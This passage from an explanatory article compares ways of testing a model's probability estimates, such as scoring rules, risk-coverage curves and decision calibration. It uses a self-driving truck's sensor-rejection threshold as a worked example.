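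The choice of $n$ can change which model scores better. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the large network VGG19 made fewer errors than the much smaller ResNet20 but was overconfident. VGG19 had the better (lower) score at $n=1$ (0.127 against 0.141) but the worse score at $n=0$ (0.312 against 0.237).

A common alternative is the area under the risk-coverage curve, which measures how the error rate among accepted outputs changes as the threshold moves. It depends only on how the outputs are ranked, so dividing every stated probability by ten leaves it unchanged. The AUROC has the same weakness, which is why it did not reveal the broken threshold in Patel and Jung's laser scans.

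Estienne and colleagues also found a text classifier whose probabilities looked useful under a standard logarithmic score, which was 0.81 times that of a trivial system that always states the class frequencies. Under their measure with $n=0$, the ratio was 1.005, so the classifier was no better than the trivial system for deciding whether to accept or reject outputs. Their measures assume that users act on the stated probabilities. A ranking measure may be enough if engineers instead tune the threshold on data and never interpret the probabilities.

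### One decision or many

Researchers disagree about how closely a test should follow the decision. Jewson would compare forecasts by the quality of the decisions they lead to if the user can specify those decisions in advance, and by a general score otherwise. A test for one decision can also need less data. *Panprediction* (2025) notes that full calibration can take more data than directly minimising a single loss.

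But an estimate that tests well for one decision may do badly when it is used for another. Suppose an estimate states a probability of 10⁻⁵ for a clean sensor and 2 × 10⁻⁴ for a dirty one, but the true probability for the dirty sensor is 10⁻². With a fallback cost of 10⁻⁴, the truck rejects every value from the dirty sensor, so the expected cost is as low as with correct probabilities. If a new fallback has ten times the cost, for instance because the truck has to slow down, the truck accepts these values and its expected cost is almost twice as high as it should be. The logarithmic score would have revealed the fault beforehand, since it is 16 per cent worse than with correct probabilities.

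Zhao and colleagues have a similar concern about hospitals, whose treatments and priorities change while the model stays the same. They propose calibrating forecasts for all decisions with a limited number of actions. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) supports this approach by proving that, once forecasts are decision calibrated, acting on them directly is the best rule in the worst case. A single forecast can provide this guarantee to many users.

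Gopalan and Hu describe an even broader test, the calibration decision loss. It is the most any user could lose by trusting the stated probabilities instead of correcting them, if payoffs range from 0 to 1. This loss is between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE. An ECE of 0.01 therefore allows a loss of up to 0.02, which is too high to show that a truck meets an acceptable uncertainty of 10⁻⁵. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) looks for measures that limit the harm to every user and can still be estimated from a small sample.

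For the truck, testing the uncertainty estimates over a range of decisions makes more sense than testing them for one decision or all of them. The truck's threshold may change from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ when the driver looks away, but it won't be 40 per cent in any version of the software. Engineers can calculate the expected loss at several thresholds within the plausible range, along with a logarithmic score to detect faults in the estimates outside that range.

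Engineers have to repeat either kind of test when conditions change. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a car that learned to drive in San Francisco and then encounters snow in Boston.
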